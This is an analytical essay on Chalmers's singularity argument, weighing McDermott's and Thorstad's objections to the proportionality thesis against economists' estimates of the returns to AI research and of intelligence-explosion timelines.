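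## Whether better designers keep producing better successors

Chalmers argues by mathematical induction that if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow, however AI+ was produced and whether or not anyone understands how it works. An induction shows that a claim holds for the first case, and that whenever it holds for one case, it holds for the next. Here the first case is AI₁, the first AI+, which exceeds its creator, AI₀, by δ. The proportionality thesis supplies the step from each machine to the next. According to the thesis, AI₁ can design a machine that exceeds anything AI₀ could design by at least δ. Since AI₀ designed AI₁, the new machine, AI₂, exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. The same reasoning then applies to AI₂ and its successors, so the argument requires the thesis to hold at every generation.

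### Ever smaller increases

McDermott called the argument unsound because, in words Chalmers quotes, a series of increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Suppose AI₀ has an intelligence of 100 and the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the one before. The gains add up to 20, so no machine in the series passes 120. If every gain were 10 instead, the series would reach 1,000 in 90 steps.

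The same thing happens with ratios. Gains of 10 per cent, 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on level off at about 1.21 times the starting point. But halving is a very steep decline, and the result changes a great deal if the gains shrink more slowly:

| Each percentage gain, compared with the one before | Where a series that starts with a 10% gain ends up |
|---|---|
| The same | Passes 100 times after 49 generations, with no limit |
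| 98% as large | Levels off near 130 times, passing 100 after 144 generations |
| 95% as large | Levels off near 7 times |
| 50% as large | Levels off near 1.21 times |

So McDermott was right that such a series has a limit, but the limit could lie beyond AI++. If AI++ is 100 times human intelligence, gains that shrink by 2 per cent a generation still reach it, while gains that shrink by 5 per cent fall far short. A critic needs to show that returns diminish quickly enough to keep the limit below AI++.

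Chalmers replied differently, saying that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which require each machine to exceed its creator by at least δ. In the halving series, AI₁ has an intelligence of 110, and the next machine, at 115, improves on it by too little to count as an AI₂. The increases in the series that Chalmers defined therefore can't fall below δ, so the series reaches AI++ if it continues.

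This repairs the logic, but it doesn't make the next machine easier to build. One could define a "great record" in the 100 metres as a time at least a tenth of a second faster than the previous great record. Thirty great records would then take at least three seconds off the time, but the definition doesn't show that a person can run that fast. Chalmers grants that a critic can question whether each machine will be able to build the next, and says only that McDermott's point about series gives no reason to doubt it. That is fair, because the series shows what would happen if returns diminished but gives no evidence that they will.

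The numbers also depend on the scale. Chalmers concedes that, for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, someone could stretch or compress the scale so that the argument fails. For example, marks in an exam with a maximum of 120 must stop rising, however able the candidates become. He therefore requires a measure that agrees reasonably well with people's intuitive judgements. This rules out the exam, but people have no firm intuitions about whether one machine is 10 per cent or only 5 per cent more intelligent than another, which is a problem for McDermott's series too.

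### Chalmers's case for the thesis

Chalmers made his positive case for the proportionality thesis in only a few sentences of the 2010 paper. He expected a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities to produce all sorts of breakthroughs, so that the next generation might gain considerably more than 10 per cent. He gave the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance, even though Chalmers thought the difference in design ability between them was relatively small.

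Chalmers also considered the worry that machines might get stuck. A designer who makes only small improvements may reach a design that no small change can improve, even though better designs exist. He gave two reasons to think this less likely. Intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many possible ways to improve it. Designers can also jump straight to a promising design that is quite different from the current one, as engineers did when they developed the jet engine instead of refining the propeller.

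Leaping is a good answer to the worry that any one method runs out, but a weaker answer to diminishing returns. Designers still have to find the next place to leap to, which may get harder as they use up the obvious ones. The proportionality thesis is supposed to settle whether greater intelligence makes up for that.

In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers describes a parody of Good's argument that shows how the thesis could fail. A teacher in an audience at Berkeley proposed a "superteacher", trained to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted this, partly because a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and partly because the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. A defender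 of Good's argument can reply that machines don't have a fixed brain of this kind. But since the parody has the same form as Good's argument, that form alone can't make the argument convincing, and it needs evidence about machine design in particular.

The symposium produced very little of this evidence. Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis. It is therefore misleading to describe McDermott and Aleksander simply as critics of proportionality, although Awret's reading of Aleksander encourages this. McDermott's objection does bear on the thesis, because ever smaller increases would make it false. But according to Chalmers, McDermott presented such increases as a flaw in the reasoning, then argued that no method can be extended without limit, and never addressed the 2010 discussion of diminishing returns. Neither man seems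 to have examined how design ability changes as intelligence increases.

### McDermott's doubt about AI++ and the reply from speed

McDermott also held that there is little reason to think AI++ is possible. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that it is, but he offered an argument from coincidence. McDermott accepted that it would be surprising if the lowest intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest possible. Chalmers argued that it would be surprising if the two were even close, since evolution wandered to the human level after exploring only a tiny part of what computation allows.

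The argument from coincidence supports AI+ much better than it supports AI++. It gives good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but AI++ requires intelligence far above that level. An upper limit at five times human intelligence would be no coincidence, and it would still rule out AI++ if AI++ means 100 times human intelligence.

Chalmers argued that even if nobody could find a much better algorithm than the human brain's, machines could still be very fast and very numerous. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years, and thought it would be as far beyond people as people are beyond a dog, if not a mouse. McDermott was willing to allow hundreds of AI+. Chalmers saw little in McDermott's objections to rule out running them very fast, so he thought something close to a singularity was possible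 even on McDermott's assumptions.

The example requires an extraordinary speed, because five years contain about 158 million seconds. It also treats the Manhattan Project as if it consisted only of thinking. Most of the project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster physicists would still have had to wait for them. Chalmers had also stipulated that speed alone does not increase intelligence, so the fallback doesn't establish the amplification premise as he defined it. But he was right that the practical consequences could be similar, at least for work that machines can do without waiting for physical processes.

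Speed also affects how long the series of generations takes. In 2010 Chalmers described an older argument, from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machines design their own processors. If they need two years to double their speed, the faster machines need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The waits halve as the gains do in McDermott's series, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't run to infinity in a finite time unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero, however large the improvements are. Chalmers's argument doesn't need growth that extreme. If each generation took six months and gained 10 per cent, 49 generations would take less than 25 years, which is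 within his timescale of "decades".

### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) examines the thesis that the symposium had neglected. He objects that the Turing example describes one moment, whereas Chalmers needs the thesis to hold through many generations. The example also comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. A critic can agree that returns were high in Turing's time and still expect them to fall.

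Thorstad also objects that Chalmers shifts between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, since he has a version of the argument that doesn't use the term "intelligence". But then the Turing example would have to show that a small advantage in design ability produced machines with much more design ability, and Turing's machines couldn't design anything. Thorstad also doubts that Turing's advantage over an average person was small. These points seem to me decisive against the example, though not against the thesis.

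Thorstad argues that returns on research usually fall, and compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen. Even a slow decline would add up to a large one over many generations.

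Chalmers limited his claim to perhaps 100 generations and to one class of machines, so Thorstad demands too much on this point when he objects that a single observation is no evidence that high growth will continue indefinitely. Even so, one example is very little support for 49 generations, let alone 100. Newer results such as TasteVal's also cover only one step, since they compare today's models with human researchers and not with the successors those models could build.

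A better reply is that falling productivity doesn't have to slow progress. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers and spent more money, and AI systems that can do research would add more researchers. One reader of Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper argued similarly that standard economic models predict accelerating growth even with strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI. Another reader answered that Thorstad gave diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt, not as a decisive one, and asked for a strong argument to overcome them. The disagreement is about whether research effort would grow faster than ideas become harder to find, which economists have tried to measure.

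### Estimates of the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated the returns to research effort, or r. If doubling the research effort eventually doubles the quality of AI software, r is 1, and if it quadruples the quality, r is 2. They measured quality by how little computing power a model needs in training to reach a given level of performance. If AI systems did all the research, better software would supply more research effort. Progress would then speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

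They used the number of published papers as a rough measure of effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models was about 1.07 to 3.21, and the other two intervals extended well below 1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out how quickly progress would accelerate at these values. In their model, the growth rate of software quality A is proportional to

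E^λ / A^β

where E is the research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The returns r are λ divided by β. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If the research effort stayed the same, each doubling of quality would therefore roughly halve the growth rate, which is the decline that Thorstad describes. But once AI systems do all the research, E doubles along with A, and that multiplies the growth rate by about 2.6. The net effect is a growth rate 1.31 times as high, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

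The assumption of full automation matters here. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

The 17-month figure is also less reliable than the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, r would stay the same but the 17 months would become about 32.

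The largest uncertainty is about computing power, which researchers need to run experiments. An explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without much more of it. In one simple model by Ho and Whitfill, computing power makes about two thirds of the contribution to research and labour makes one third. If only labour grows, all their estimates of r fall by a factor of three, to below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. They found that extra labour can largely make up for a lack of computing power if useful experiments don't have to grow along with the largest models, but not if they do. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet has the data to settle this.

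Even with an r below 1, progress in this model slows without reaching a limit, so a low r would not vindicate McDermott. With the averages above and the reduction for computing power, each doubling of software quality would take about 46 per cent longer than the last. If the first took 4.5 months, seven doublings, or a 128-fold improvement, would still take less than eleven years. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, there must be physical limits, but nobody knows how far away they are. Chalmers needs only a large, finite improvement within decades, which doesn't require the accelerating progress that an r above 1 would bring.

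The more serious problem for Chalmers is that a 128-fold improvement in software quality is not a 128-fold increase in intelligence. If better software only reduces the computing power AI systems need, the same chips can run more of them, and research effort grows in proportion. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour, not intelligence, though he regards it as something like a lower bound because the systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world.

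To cover systems that become more capable rather than more numerous, Chan and colleagues assume that research effort rises in proportion to capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. This is very close to the proportionality thesis, so their estimates can't be used to test whether more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent successors. The estimates do give some support to Chalmers's fallback, in which large numbers of fast AI+ do much of what AI++ would do.
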